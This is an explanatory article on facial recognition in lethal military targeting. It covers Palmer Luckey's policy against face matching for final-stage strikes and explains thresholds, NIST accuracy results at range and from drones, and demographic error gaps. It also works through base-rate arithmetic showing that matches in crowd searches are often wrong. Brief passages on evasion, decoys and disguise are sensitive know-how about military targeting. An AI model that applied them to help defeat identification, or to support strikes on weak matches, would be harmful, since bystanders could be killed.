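# Facial recognition in lethal military targeting: errors, spoofing and the dispute over its use

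## What is the disagreement about, and how does facial recognition work?

Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces to identify the person or check whether they are a particular person. Phones use it to unlock, police forces use it to search photographs of suspects, and armed forces use it too. *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law* (Rosenzweig and Pacholska, 2025) mentions its use in Gaza to identify hostages and in Ukraine to identify prisoners of war and the dead. The dispute is about a narrower use, in which a face match helps determine whom a weapon kills. It is sharpest over final-stage targeting, the last step before a weapon is released or strikes, when a person or machine confirms the target.

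Palmer Luckey, who founded the US weapons company Anduril Industries in 2017, objects to that use. He told The Axios Show that he and Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, have "a kind of internal policy" on the matter. He said facial recognition is "probably the wrong tool" for the final-stage targeting of kinetic weapons, which do physical damage, such as missiles and attack drones. He called it a great tool for police investigations but a bad one for "deciding who lives and who dies in a split-second decision". He said Anduril had never built it into any of its systems because the drawbacks far outweigh the gains. The quotations come from Defence Connect's *Tech talk*, an Australian trade report, which dates the interview to March 2026 and its publication to 14 July. Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), which reported other parts of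 the conversation on 15 March, confirms the interview date.

Luckey made several claims that need different kinds of evidence. Measurement can test his claim that the technology makes errors. His claim that people can trick it on purpose is about spoofing, which means presenting a face, mask, picture or altered appearance so that the system errs in the way the deceiver wants. Some deceivers want to avoid recognition (evasion), and others want the system to mistake them for another particular person (impersonation). Whether such errors are tolerable in a split-second lethal decision depends on how much time and information anyone has to catch a wrong match before the weapon arrives. His praise for police use assumes that investigators catch wrong matches.

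The last claim, that the gains fall far short of the harm, is the hardest to test because it depends on what soldiers would use instead. Without face matching, they still have to decide whether they have the right person, perhaps from a phone signal, a car or a habit of visiting a certain house, and those clues can also mislead. Face matching could have a high error rate and still be more accurate than the alternative, and Luckey did not say what he was comparing it with.

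### What Luckey's policy leaves open

His statement covers the final stage, so it does not rule out face matching earlier, when analysts list people to attack or search for someone on the list. However, his remark that Anduril has never integrated the technology suggests that the company does not supply it for those steps either. He did not mention other ways of recognising a person, such as by gait or iris. He described what Anduril puts into its products and did not address what a customer might connect to them.

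Luckey's account is also the only public evidence for the policy, though an older document supports a small part of his account. In written answers that the campaign group Privacy International has posted online, Anduril (2019) said its cameras on the US border did not use facial recognition. The company's Lattice software sorted what the sensors detected into types, typically "person", "vehicle" or "drone", and alerted a human operator, who could dismiss the alert or look at the image. The answers were about the border system, not weapons.

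The difference between detecting a person and identifying a particular one matters for Anduril's newer equipment. In the SpyCast podcast episode *Palmer Luckey on the Next Generation of Intelligence* (2026), Luckey described EagleEye, a soldier's helmet with a display that combines data from troops, aircraft and satellites and can show its wearer "where the guy you're trying to shoot is". He did not explain how the system would know that the man is an enemy. Asked about overreliance, he imagined enemy tracking that was 99% accurate and conceded that a soldier who depended on it might overlook the remaining 1%. He treated that as a problem for training and discipline. So he accepts fallible software close to the moment of firing, at least when the error he has in mind is failing to show an enemy.

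He does not object to autonomous weapons either, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. "I love killer robots," he said in a TED appearance in April 2025, according to Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey*. He argued there for judging each use "problem by problem" rather than writing off a whole category of technology. GPB reported in 2024 that he had said one Anduril strike drone can look for targets, identify them and fly into them.

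He is very confident that machines can recognise ships. In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026), he said he would bet his life that a system would never confuse a Chinese destroyer with a fishing boat, given the destroyer's heat, outline, radio emissions and wake. Faces are harder to tell apart, which helps to explain his doubts about facial recognition. A destroyer differs from a fishing boat in several independent ways, and the system only has to tell one class of object from another. Facial recognition has to pick out one person, though all human faces share the same layout and the face is often the only evidence available.

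In the March interview, he also backed the Pentagon in its quarrel with the AI company Anthropic, which had sought to keep its models out of domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Axios quoted him objecting to a "patchwork" of limits that differ from one supplier to the next. That objection is in some tension with his own policy, but he need not be contradicting himself, because declining to build a feature is different from restricting how a buyer may use a product. On this view, his rule about faces binds only Anduril, and he would presumably leave the general question to the government.

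Rosenzweig and Pacholska, on the other side, hold that the law of war is neutral about technology and that forces could lawfully use facial recognition in targeting if they meet other conditions. They expect such use soon, since some states already own drones with facial recognition software for acquiring targets. However, they mostly defend using a face match to add to other intelligence and inform a human decision. They consider a weapon that attacks on a face match alone, with no limits of time or place and no way to abort, too far from military practice to be a useful test case. Luckey's objection is strongest against something close to that weapon. Much of the disagreement therefore concerns cases between these two, where a person nominally makes the decision but has only seconds to do it, with a match on the screen.

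### How the software recognises a face

The first step is face detection, in which the software finds the regions of an image that contain a face. A phone camera does this when it focuses on people, without needing to know who they are.

The software then aligns the face. It locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose, then rotates, scales and crops the picture until those landmarks sit in standard positions. This works well for a person looking into a camera but poorly for a face turned far to one side or filmed from steeply above, because part of the face is missing from the picture and rotating the image cannot restore it.

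A neural network, a program that engineers train on examples, then converts the aligned picture into a list of numbers, often several hundred. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) calls this list a "template"; other writers call it an "embedding" or "faceprint". Training on very large collections of photographs adjusts the network until two pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. In most current systems nobody chooses what the numbers measure, although Rosenzweig and Pacholska describe a formula that the software derives from points on the face, which suggests something like a table of measurements. An operator who reads the numbers will learn little about why two faces matched.

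The software then measures how similar two templates are. A common measure treats each list as an arrow in space and takes the cosine of the angle between the arrows. For templates a and b,

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers and |a| is the length of the arrow. Take toy templates of two numbers each. The stored photograph gives (0.6, 0.8) and a new picture gives (0.8, 0.6). Both arrows have length 1, so the similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A second picture gives (1, 0), and its similarity to the stored photograph is only 0.6.

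Finally, the system reports a match if the similarity score is above a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, only the first picture matches.

Facial recognition systems can perform two different tasks. Verification, or one-to-one comparison, checks whether a face belongs to one named person, as a phone does when it unlocks. Identification, or one-to-many search, checks whether a face matches any in a stored set called a watchlist. Each face on the watchlist adds another comparison and another chance of error, and the person in front of the camera may not be on the list at all.

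Identification also tends to produce a list of possible matches instead of a single answer. In a report on software for British police, the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) describes searches that return the stored images most like the submitted one. The operator can set both the threshold and the number of candidates. A detective can work through such a list, but a weapon requires a yes or no.

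Rosenzweig and Pacholska link verification, which they call "authentication", and identification to two kinds of targeted killing. Targeted killing is planned lethal force against a specific, named individual who is not in custody. They argue that verification would be particularly useful against combatants, while identification would suit attacks on civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, because the attacker has to pick them out from the people around them. If they are right, identification, the harder technical task, would be used where bystanders are present.

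They rate facial recognition as less accurate than iris or fingerprint recognition, but they say armies would want it because it works at a distance and without the person's cooperation. An enemy therefore need not know that anyone holds his biometric data.

### The threshold and the two kinds of error

A system can make two kinds of error. In a false match (a false positive), it reports that two images show the same person when they do not. In a missed match (a false negative), it fails to recognise a person it should have recognised. Adjusting the threshold to make one error less common makes the other more common.

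Suppose a camera takes ten pictures, five of a wanted man and five of other people, and the software scores how closely each one matches the man's stored photograph. His pictures score 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.66 and 0.52, and the low scores are low because he was moving or in shadow. The pictures of other people score 0.71, 0.58, 0.43, 0.35 and 0.20.

| Threshold | Correct matches | Missed matches | False matches |
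|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

No threshold removes both errors, because one stranger's picture scores higher against the stored photograph (0.71) than two of the wanted man's own pictures do. Better software or better images would move the two groups of scores further apart, while moving the threshold only changes whom the errors harm.

An accuracy figure therefore means little without the threshold used to produce it. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests verification software by setting the threshold so that false matches occur in no more than one in 100,000 or one in a million comparisons of different people. It then measures how many true matches the software misses.

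When the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's Rekognition software on members of the US Congress, the software wrongly matched twenty-eight of them with police photographs of people who had been arrested. According to Rosenzweig and Pacholska, Amazon replied that the group had used a threshold of 80% when the company recommended 95% for law enforcement. These percentages are points on the software's own scale, so a score of 95% does not by itself mean a 95% chance that the two pictures show the same person. Rosenzweig and Pacholska know of no unclassified information on the threshold that any armed force would require in battle, so outsiders cannot tell whether a military system would favour false matches or missed ones.

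Which error is worse depends on the purpose of the search. If the watchlist contains people to attack, a false match can get a stranger killed, while a missed match lets a target go. If it contains hostages, a missed match is worse because soldiers could shoot one of them. A force that used the same software for both jobs would want a different threshold for each.

### Where a face match could enter a strike

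Rosenzweig and Pacholska point out that in a conventional war between armies, soldiers are lawful targets because of their status, which their uniforms show, and their individual identities are generally irrelevant. Faces matter when the enemy does not wear a uniform or when the attacking force is looking for a particular person.

Military descriptions of an attack vary in detail. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, said an Army headset was meant to help soldiers "detect, identify, and engage the enemy". A planned strike on a named person has more steps than that, and a face match could be used at nearly all of them.

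| Stage | What happens | Possible use of a face match |
|---|---|---|
| Building the target list | Analysts gather evidence on people whom the force may attack | Identification puts a name to an unknown face in a photograph or video |
| Finding | Drones, cameras and informants look for a listed person | Identification compares every visible face with the watchlist |
| Tracking | Operators follow the person and observe the surroundings | Verification checks that it is still the same person after a break in view |
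| Approval | A commander weighs the evidence and the likely harm to bystanders | The match is one piece of evidence among several |
| Final confirmation | An operator, or the weapon itself, confirms the target just before release or impact | Verification against the target's photograph, or a watchlist search by an autonomous weapon |
| Assessment | The force establishes whom it hit | Verification of the dead |

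Luckey's policy concerns final confirmation, after which little more can be done to check a match. An analyst who gets a doubtful match while building a list can ask for another photograph or look for a second source, and may have weeks to do so. An operator who gets one with the weapon ready has to decide whether to fire. If an autonomous weapon makes the comparison in flight, there may be nobody to see the match score.

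Mistakes in the early stages can carry through to the later ones, which rely on their results. Agencies can query one another's databases for a faceprint, in what Rosenzweig and Pacholska call a "ping and ring" arrangement, so a watchlist photograph may come from an organisation that the people planning the strike have never dealt with. Before using force, a military must reach positive identification, a reasonable certainty that the target is what it believes it to be. A face match at the end provides only part of that, because it indicates that the person in view resembles the person in the stored photograph, but not whether that person did what the file alleges. If an analyst attached the wrong photograph to a name months earlier, even a flawless final match will identify the wrong person.

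## How accurate is facial recognition from a distance or from a drone?

Much of the public evidence on accuracy comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests developers' software on photographs it keeps secret from them. Its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation covers both verification (checking whether two photographs show the same person) and identification (searching for a face in a database). The leading systems now make few errors on good photographs. Error rates rise when the person is farther away or their head is turned, and they also depend on who is in the picture.

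### Posed photographs and border checks

In the March 2026 round of verification tests, software from the company Iris ID came 112th out of more than 350 algorithms at comparing border photographs with one another. It missed 1.08% of true matches at a threshold that let through one false match per million comparisons, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) rates the border photographs as medium quality, with faults in head pose, cropping and exposure. They also serve as the webcam pictures in one of the identification tests.

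Other categories are harder. One uses pictures from border kiosks, taken without supervision according to Neurotechnology, a developer that takes part in the tests. Some of these pictures show more than one face. Another category uses heads turned by 45 degrees or more. A new algorithm from the US company ROC came fourth on police mugshots but fourteenth on turned heads, so the best software for portraits may not be the best for side views.

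Identification is the harder task, but accuracy on good photographs is still high. In 2023 the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of faces in a test with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported a missed-match rate of 0.15% for software from the Japanese company NEC. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had placed first in the 12-million-person mugshot test. It also said it had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, but it published no error rates with the rankings.

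Such percentages are hard to interpret without knowing which of two measures they use. Under the first, which NIST considers suitable for police investigations, the software succeeds if it ranks the right person first, whatever the score. Under the second, the right person must also score above a high threshold. This measure suits automatic uses such as boarding an aircraft, and it is the one that matters for a weapon. Because of the added condition, the software misses at least as many people under the second measure as under the first.

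Some of the false matches that remain in the mugshot test have little to do with image quality. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, attributes high scores between supposedly different people to twins, siblings and filing errors that list one person under two identities. Even very good software would have difficulty telling a wanted man from a brother who shares his house.

Grother, who works on the NIST tests, also put his own 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. They ranked it first, with a high score, when given pictures that showed him in full profile, in shadow and with his head tilted by 55 degrees. They failed on others. One picture did not bring up his portrait among the top fifty candidates, and with another only one algorithm found it, in fifteenth place. Photos of one man cannot give an error rate, but they show that current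 software can recognize a face that is not looking into the camera.

Older software performs much worse. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave the pair a similarity score that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach. One algorithm from 2014 gave it a score that 48% of pairs of strangers would reach. A military system not updated for years could therefore perform far worse than the published results.

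### People filmed on the move

Rosenzweig and Pacholska give a success rate of over 99% for photographs made for facial recognition, and an error rate that can reach 20% or more for poorer ones, such as pictures of someone in motion. NIST's video tests cover the range between those two figures. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compares the best software of 2015 with the best of 2024. Eleven developers submitted 31 algorithms to the later round, which tested how well the software matched people in video clips to watchlists made mostly from still photographs.

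| Footage | People on the watchlist | False matches at the chosen threshold | Missed matches, best of 2015 | Missed matches, best of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate, one webcam | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area, two webcams | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Public space, professional and older cameras | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena, consumer cameras | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse, professional cameras | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
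| Television and news footage | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The zeros are rounded, and the rows are not strictly comparable because the thresholds differ. The sports arena result, for instance, came with 200 false matches. Even so, the improvement since 2015 is large, and the older results are no longer good evidence that the software fails on surveillance video.

The exception is the news footage, in which celebrities often turn far away from the camera and are matched against informal reference pictures. The best software of 2024 still missed one in five of these people. An armed force may well face the same conditions, with a watchlist photograph that comes from social media or an earlier surveillance video instead of a passport office.

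NIST's test is also easier than a strike would be, because it counts a search as successful if the software recognises the person at any point in the clip. A single moment when he looks towards the camera can be enough. In the last seconds of a weapon's flight, he might never look towards its camera.

### Long range and high angles

The 2024 round added footage from 300, 650 and 1,000 metres. Hom and colleagues report that recognition is possible at 300 metres even through strong turbulence (heat haze), but that accuracy falls significantly at 650 metres and beyond. They measured this with a watchlist of 48,000 people and a threshold at which 1% of people not on it would produce a false match. The number of bystanders that would put at risk in a single strike depends partly on how many strangers the camera sees.

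The people in that footage were cooperative, and the cameras had long lenses. A target who is walking away or looking at the ground shows less of their face, and a small drone cannot carry a heavy telescope. The 300-metre result is better read as showing what a good camera can do than as the working range of a weapon.

Another set of footage is closer to military surveillance. Cameras on poles and drones filmed people standing or walking below, at distances from close range to more than a kilometre. The software had to find them on watchlists that averaged only 559 people. Each person on a watchlist could have several still photographs and videos, and the collection included high-quality stills taken from different angles. An armed force would not usually have posed photographs from several sides of a person it is hunting, and a single old photograph would give the software much less to compare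 with the view from above.

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, helped to pay for the 2024 test, according to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024). IARPA also set up its own research programme on the problem, BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range). BRIAR combines the face with body shape and gait, the way a person walks, so that the software has other information to use when the face covers only a few pixels.

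NIST left body shape and gait out of its video test, so the scores above measure only face recognition. Adding body shape and gait could plausibly improve accuracy a good deal at long range. In a war, though, a loose coat or a heavy pack hides the shape of the body, and gait can't be measured while a person is sitting in a car.

### What goes wrong in the picture

Most image faults lower the similarity score the software gives to two pictures of the same person, which leads to missed matches. Some also raise the score for pictures of different people, and these are more dangerous in targeting because they produce false matches.

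Distance reduces the number of pixels on the face. The number is easy to estimate:

pixels across the face = width of the face × pixels across the image ÷ width of the scene.

The table compares a lens with a 10-degree field of view and one with a 2-degree field. The face is 15 centimetres wide, and the camera's image is 3,840 pixels across, the usual width for 4K video.

| Distance | Scene width at 10° | Pixels across the face | Scene width at 2° | Pixels across the face |
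|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 17 m | 33 | 3.5 m | 165 |
| 300 m | 52 m | 11 | 10 m | 55 |
| 650 m | 114 m | 5 | 23 m | 25 |

The longer lens gives five times as many pixels but covers a fifth of the width, so the operator has to know where to point it. These figures are upper limits, because blur and video compression remove detail.

Grother warns that software may match a tiny face to the wrong person, which is worse than failing to recognise it. In an example with a picture of only 32 by 24 pixels, the software gave a high score to two different people. This probably happens because the network never learned to separate faces in such pictures, so their templates end up close together. He advises keeping such pictures out of the software altogether. An armed force could do this by setting a minimum face size, but it would then get no answer at long range.

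The angle of view also matters. Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the range of conditions within which users can expect the software to work. In a well-posed picture, he says, the head is turned sideways or tilted up or down by no more than 5 degrees. A drone 100 metres up and 100 metres away along the ground photographs a person at a downward angle of 45 degrees. From there the forehead and hair fill more of the picture, and a cap can hide the eyes. His own photographs show that software can work far outside the envelope, but both kinds of error become more common as a head turns sideways.

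Motion blur smears the fine detail that distinguishes one face from another. Heat haze also distorts this detail, but the distortion changes from frame to frame, and a longer lens magnifies it along with the face. Video partly compensates for both problems because software can pick out the clearest frames or combine several. This helps less when an operator watches over a weak radio link, because compression discards detail to save bandwidth.

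Harsh or poor light hides features in shadow, and scarves, masks and sunglasses cover them. When less of the face is visible, the wanted man's match score tends to drop, and strangers can also become harder to tell apart. Apple, in a passage that Grother quotes, warns that the chance of someone else unlocking a phone by face rises when the owner uses the feature with a mask. Covering the face makes recognition just as difficult when people do it for ordinary reasons, such as dust or cold, as when they do it to avoid being recognized.

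Facial recognition can fail when the reference photograph is old, even if the new picture is good. Faces change with age, and they change fastest in the teens. Grother reports that one algorithm from the US company Clearview AI failed to match 15.5% of female travellers and 22.3% of male travellers whose reference pictures had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. The algorithm did best on people who were between 30 and 60 in the reference picture, and some competing algorithms did much better overall. A young fighter whose only photograph on file comes from a school record or a childhood identity card would be among the people who are harder to match.

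Injury has a comparable effect, and Grother lists it with ageing, childhood and very poor images among the main causes of the errors that remain. *Failures in Face Recognition* (Schneier, 2025) cites a WIRED report in which some people with unusual faces, whether from birth, illness or an accident, described losing access to public services because face verification failed. Burns, swelling and bandages are common in war, so a force that used the software to avoid shooting hostages would have to expect that some hostages no longer looked like their photographs.

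### Differences by sex, age and region of origin

A system's overall false-match rate is an average over many kinds of people. NIST reported in 2019 that false matches were more frequent among women, people of East Asian and African origin, the old and the very young, with large differences between algorithms. The pattern persists in most of the software that developers have submitted to NIST since.

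Grother gives the example of a 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics, set at a threshold with a nominal rate of about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. Among Polish men aged 20 to 35, the software falsely matched different men about once in 16,000 comparisons. The rate was about one in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or younger and one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65.

The last figure overstates the problem for targeting, because elderly women are seldom on a list of people to attack and the software rarely confuses a woman with a man. But even among men of fighting age (20 to 35), the same algorithm's false-match rate differed about fifteenfold between the regions with the lowest and highest rates.

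Identification, which searches for a face in a watchlist, shows similar gaps between demographic groups. In one NIST example, among women who were not on the watchlist, an algorithm falsely matched East Asians about 200 times as often as East Europeans. A second algorithm falsely matched West African women about 19 times as often as East European women. A third falsely matched no group more than three times as often as East Europeans.

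Part of such a gap can come from the watchlist, because a larger number of similar faces gives the software more chances to make a false match. The test watchlist held about 94,000 East Asian women and 28,000 East European women, a ratio of a little over three, which explains only a small part of a 200-fold difference. It held fewer than 11,000 West African women, so the software made more false matches for them despite having fewer chances.

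All these comparisons use one fixed threshold for everybody, as working systems do, because the software usually cannot adjust to the person in the picture. An army might set its threshold using photographs of its own soldiers, most of them from one region, and accept the false-match rate it measures. If it then used the system on a population on another continent, the real rate could be ten or a hundred times higher, and nothing on the operator's screen would show the change.

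The differences between groups vary from one algorithm to another. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false-match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that the faces in the training data matter a good deal. He recommends choosing software with small differences between groups, checking who gets mistaken for whom once it is in use, and raising the threshold where false matches are too common. An army could do all of this if it had enough pictures of the local population for a proper test. But a higher threshold would also produce more missed matches, which a commander under pressure to find someone may be reluctant to accept.

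### Battlefield conditions without a public test

No public test reproduces the last seconds before a strike, when a target who knows that a drone is hunting him has good reason to keep his head down. NIST's *Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* describes the people in its original footage, filmed by one fixed camera, as generally "neither cooperative nor actively uncooperative". The 2024 round added drones and longer distances but again left out people who try to avoid recognition.

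The published results also do not cover smoke, dust, the glare of fires, or faces under helmets or bandages. They do not cover cameras on weapons diving towards a person, where the face appears larger as the weapon approaches but there is less time left to compare it. Video broken up by jamming and reference photographs taken from drones are not covered either.

NIST's video test also doesn't show whether a small computer inside a drone could run the software fast enough to keep up with a crowd. The test allowed up to 1.5 seconds per frame for each person, on one core of a server processor and without the graphics chips that normally speed up such work. Those limits allow a fair comparison between developers, but they don't reproduce the conditions on a drone. Armed forces may have measured some of this in secret, but outsiders could not check those results.

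## How likely is it that a matched face belongs to the wrong person?

A false-match rate is the chance that the software will match a stranger. An operator looking at a match needs a different figure, the chance that a matched person is a stranger. Confusing the two is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. For example, a false-match rate of one in a thousand does not mean that a matched person has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a stranger.

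To get from one figure to the other, the operator also needs the prior probability, or base rate, which is how likely it was before the comparison that this person was the target. Bayes' rule combines them. In words, the probability that a matched person is the target is the number of correct matches divided by the number of all matches, correct and false. In symbols, with T for "this is the target" and M for "the software reports a match",

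P(T | M) = P(M | T) P(T) / [P(M | T) P(T) + P(M | not T) P(not T)].

The upright bar means "given". P(M | T) is the rate at which the software recognises the target, and P(M | not T) is the false-match rate. The rule is easier to use with odds:

odds after a match = odds before × P(M | T) / P(M | not T).

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how strong a match is as evidence. The rates in the drone examples that follow are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon.

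### Searching a crowd for one man

Suppose a drone scans 10,000 people for one man who is among them. The software recognises him 90% of the time and falsely matches each of the others 0.1% of the time. On average it produces about ten false matches (9,999 × 0.001) and 0.9 correct ones, so a match is right about 8% of the time. A drone that attacked the first person it matched would hit the wrong person about nine times in ten, even though the software correctly rejects 99.9% of strangers.

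If there is only an even chance that the man is in the crowd, the 8% chance that a match is right falls to about 4%, because every match is wrong when he is somewhere else. For a match to be right 99% of the time when he is present, the false-match rate would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million.

The calculation slightly understates what the software can do because it treats all matches alike. A score far above the threshold is stronger evidence than one just above it, so a force that scanned the whole crowd before acting could identify its target more reliably by looking at the highest score.

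The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how many wanted people pass the camera. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in London in 2024–25 were correct. The cameras scanned more than three million faces, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, and the false-alert rate was 0.0003%, or three per million. Nearly all the alerts were correct because that rate is less than 1/300 of the drone's and because many wanted people passed the cameras.

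Nearly every alert in the Metropolitan Police's operation was correct, but British Transport Police cameras at London railway stations produced only one alert, which was false. They scanned over 330,000 faces, according to the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). At the Metropolitan Police's false alert rate, that many faces would produce one false alert on average. The two systems may therefore have been about equally good at rejecting strangers, although a single alert is weak evidence. Either no wanted person passed the station cameras or the software missed those who did.

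*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) argues that the European Union's courts and lawmakers struggle to account for this when dealing with mass surveillance.

### Longer watchlists

The drone was looking for one man, but false matches multiply when the watchlist is longer. If the software compares a face with N people, each comparison has a false-match rate f, and the errors are independent, then the chance of at least one false match is

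1 − (1 − f)^N ≈ N × f.

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* sets out this formula. The shorter version on the right works while N × f is small. With a false-match rate of one in a million, it gives these figures:

| People on the watchlist | Chance of a false match per face | People falsely matched in a crowd of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
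| 1,000,000 | 63% | 6,300 |

The drone's 0.1% could therefore come from very good software searching for a thousand people. British police guidance suggests the same figure as the limit for most live operations.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) applies the same rule to a real product. Volunteers walked through London crowds past police cameras, and the software recognised them 89% of the time. The laboratory used results from a watchlist of about 180,000 images to calculate false-alert rates of one in 5,700 for a list of 18,000 and one in 57,000 for a list of 1,800. If one wanted man were in a crowd of 10,000, about a third of alerts would be correct with the list of 18,000 and about 84% with the list of 1,800. The false-alert rates are based on very few errors, since only three volunteers set off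 a false alert even with the full list.

Assuming that errors are independent can overestimate or underestimate the risk of a false match. NIST notes that a significant minority of search algorithms do not work as a series of separate comparisons, and some of them keep the false-match rate steady as the list grows. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) explains that false matches cluster among similar people, so people from groups that are heavily represented on a watchlist are falsely matched more often.

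This increases the risk to bystanders in a war, because an army's watchlist would probably consist mostly of local men of fighting age. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 people on a list are local men, and the software has a ten-in-a-million chance of confusing a local bystander with each of them, but a one-in-a-million chance of confusing him with each of the other 1,000. His chance of a false match is then about 9%, compared with 1% if the lower rate applied to everyone.

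Differences in false-match rates between demographic groups also affect a search for one man. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) tested software on computer-generated people, with the threshold set for an average false-match rate of 0.1%. In video, one system falsely matched Indonesian and Afro-Caribbean faces at 2 to 2.5 times that average. If the software falsely matched people in the drone's crowd at 2.5 times the average rate, a match would be right less than 4% of the time.

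### The 2018 test on members of Congress

The American Civil Liberties Union's test of Amazon's Rekognition shows that a long list of faces and a low match threshold can together produce false matches. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) reports that the group used public photographs of every member of the House and Senate to search 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs, with the software on its default settings. The software falsely matched 28 members, and nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress.

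The software falsely matched 28 of 535 members of Congress, or about 5%. Each member was compared with 25,000 arrest photographs, so the rate was roughly one false match per 480,000 comparisons, which would have looked excellent if Amazon had quoted it alone. The base rate also matters, because if none of the members appeared in the arrest photographs, every match was bound to be wrong, whatever the threshold.

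Amazon blamed the group's 80% threshold. It first recommended 95%, then raised that to 99% the next day, according to *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018) by Matt Wood, a manager in Amazon's cloud division. Wood also said that the company had repeated the test with a collection of faces 30 times larger and found no false matches, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). At the original test's error rate, a collection that large would have produced false matches for about 430 of the 535 members if errors were independent, so Amazon was right that the threshold made an enormous difference.

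A higher threshold makes missed matches more common, but Wood gave no figure for them. The ACLU did not count them either, and it did not answer when Route Fifty asked whether it would retest with a higher threshold.

Advice on thresholds also helps only if customers follow it. The ACLU (2018) pointed out that a 2017 guide by Amazon and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, used a threshold of 85%. The sheriff's office later said that it neither set nor used a threshold, as Biometric Update reported in *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. Working this way is less risky if someone checks the results. NIST's Patrick Grother told Route Fifty that investigators with time to examine a ranked list of candidates can set the threshold near zero, but that a system needs a high threshold when there are too many searches for staff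 to check. A weapon that is about to strike also needs a high threshold.

Suppose a higher threshold cut the drone's false-match rate to one in a million but reduced its chance of recognising the man from 90% to 60%. A match would then be right about 98% of the time. Nasir Memon, a computer scientist at New York University, warned in the same article that a very high threshold also makes it easier to escape recognition by slightly changing one's appearance.

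This arithmetic is still needed when the score is very high, because the score doesn't account for how many strangers the camera has already seen or for any other evidence about who the person is. *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, notes that even a score of 99% does not guarantee a match.

### Confirming a suspected target

Suppose the drone is watching one man, and other intelligence already gives an 80% chance that he is the target, or odds of 4 to 1. With the same rates as in the crowd, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.001 = 900, so a match raises the odds to 3,600 to 1, a probability of about 99.97%. About one match in 3,600 would be wrong, compared with nine in ten in the crowd.

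The chance of a wrong match depends on who else the matched man could be. The 0.1% rate applies to unrelated strangers, but the people found at a wanted man's house include his relatives. The wanted man may also have arranged for someone to be mistaken for him, or have disguised himself.

| If he is not the target, he is | Chance that the target matches | Chance that the other man matches | Probability of target after a match | Probability of target after no match |
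|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 90% | 0.1% | 99.97% | 29% |
| A brother who resembles him | 90% | 10% | 97% | 31% |
| A decoy | 90% | 50% | 88% | 44% |
| A decoy, and the real target is disguised | 30% | 50% | 71% | 85% |

In the last row, a match lowers the probability that the person is the target from 80% to 71%, because the decoy is more likely to match than the real target is. An operator who took the match as confirmation would be treating evidence against the identification as evidence for it. The algorithm could be the same in the first row and the last, so a figure for its accuracy is of little use without information about what the force is using it for and what the opponent has done to counter it.

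The table also shows a benefit of the technology. When the alternative is a stranger, the absence of a match cuts the probability that the person is the target from 80% to 29%, which would give a careful commander good reason to hold fire. But commanders might instead blame the missing match on a bad camera angle.

Checking more frames of video will not necessarily expose a wrong match. A brother who resembles the target in one frame will probably resemble him in the next, so ten matches from a single pass are much weaker evidence than ten independent matches.

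The 80% needs scrutiny too. If analysts based it partly on an earlier face match against the same photograph, the final match counts the same evidence twice. They may also have combined many weak signs, such as places visited and phone contacts. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that looks for 1,000 such signs, each of which fits an innocent person 0.5% of the time, and flags anyone with at least 15. In a city of a million innocent people, it would flag about 226. An innocent person has almost no chance of showing 15 signs specified in advance, but the system counts any 15 of the 1,000.

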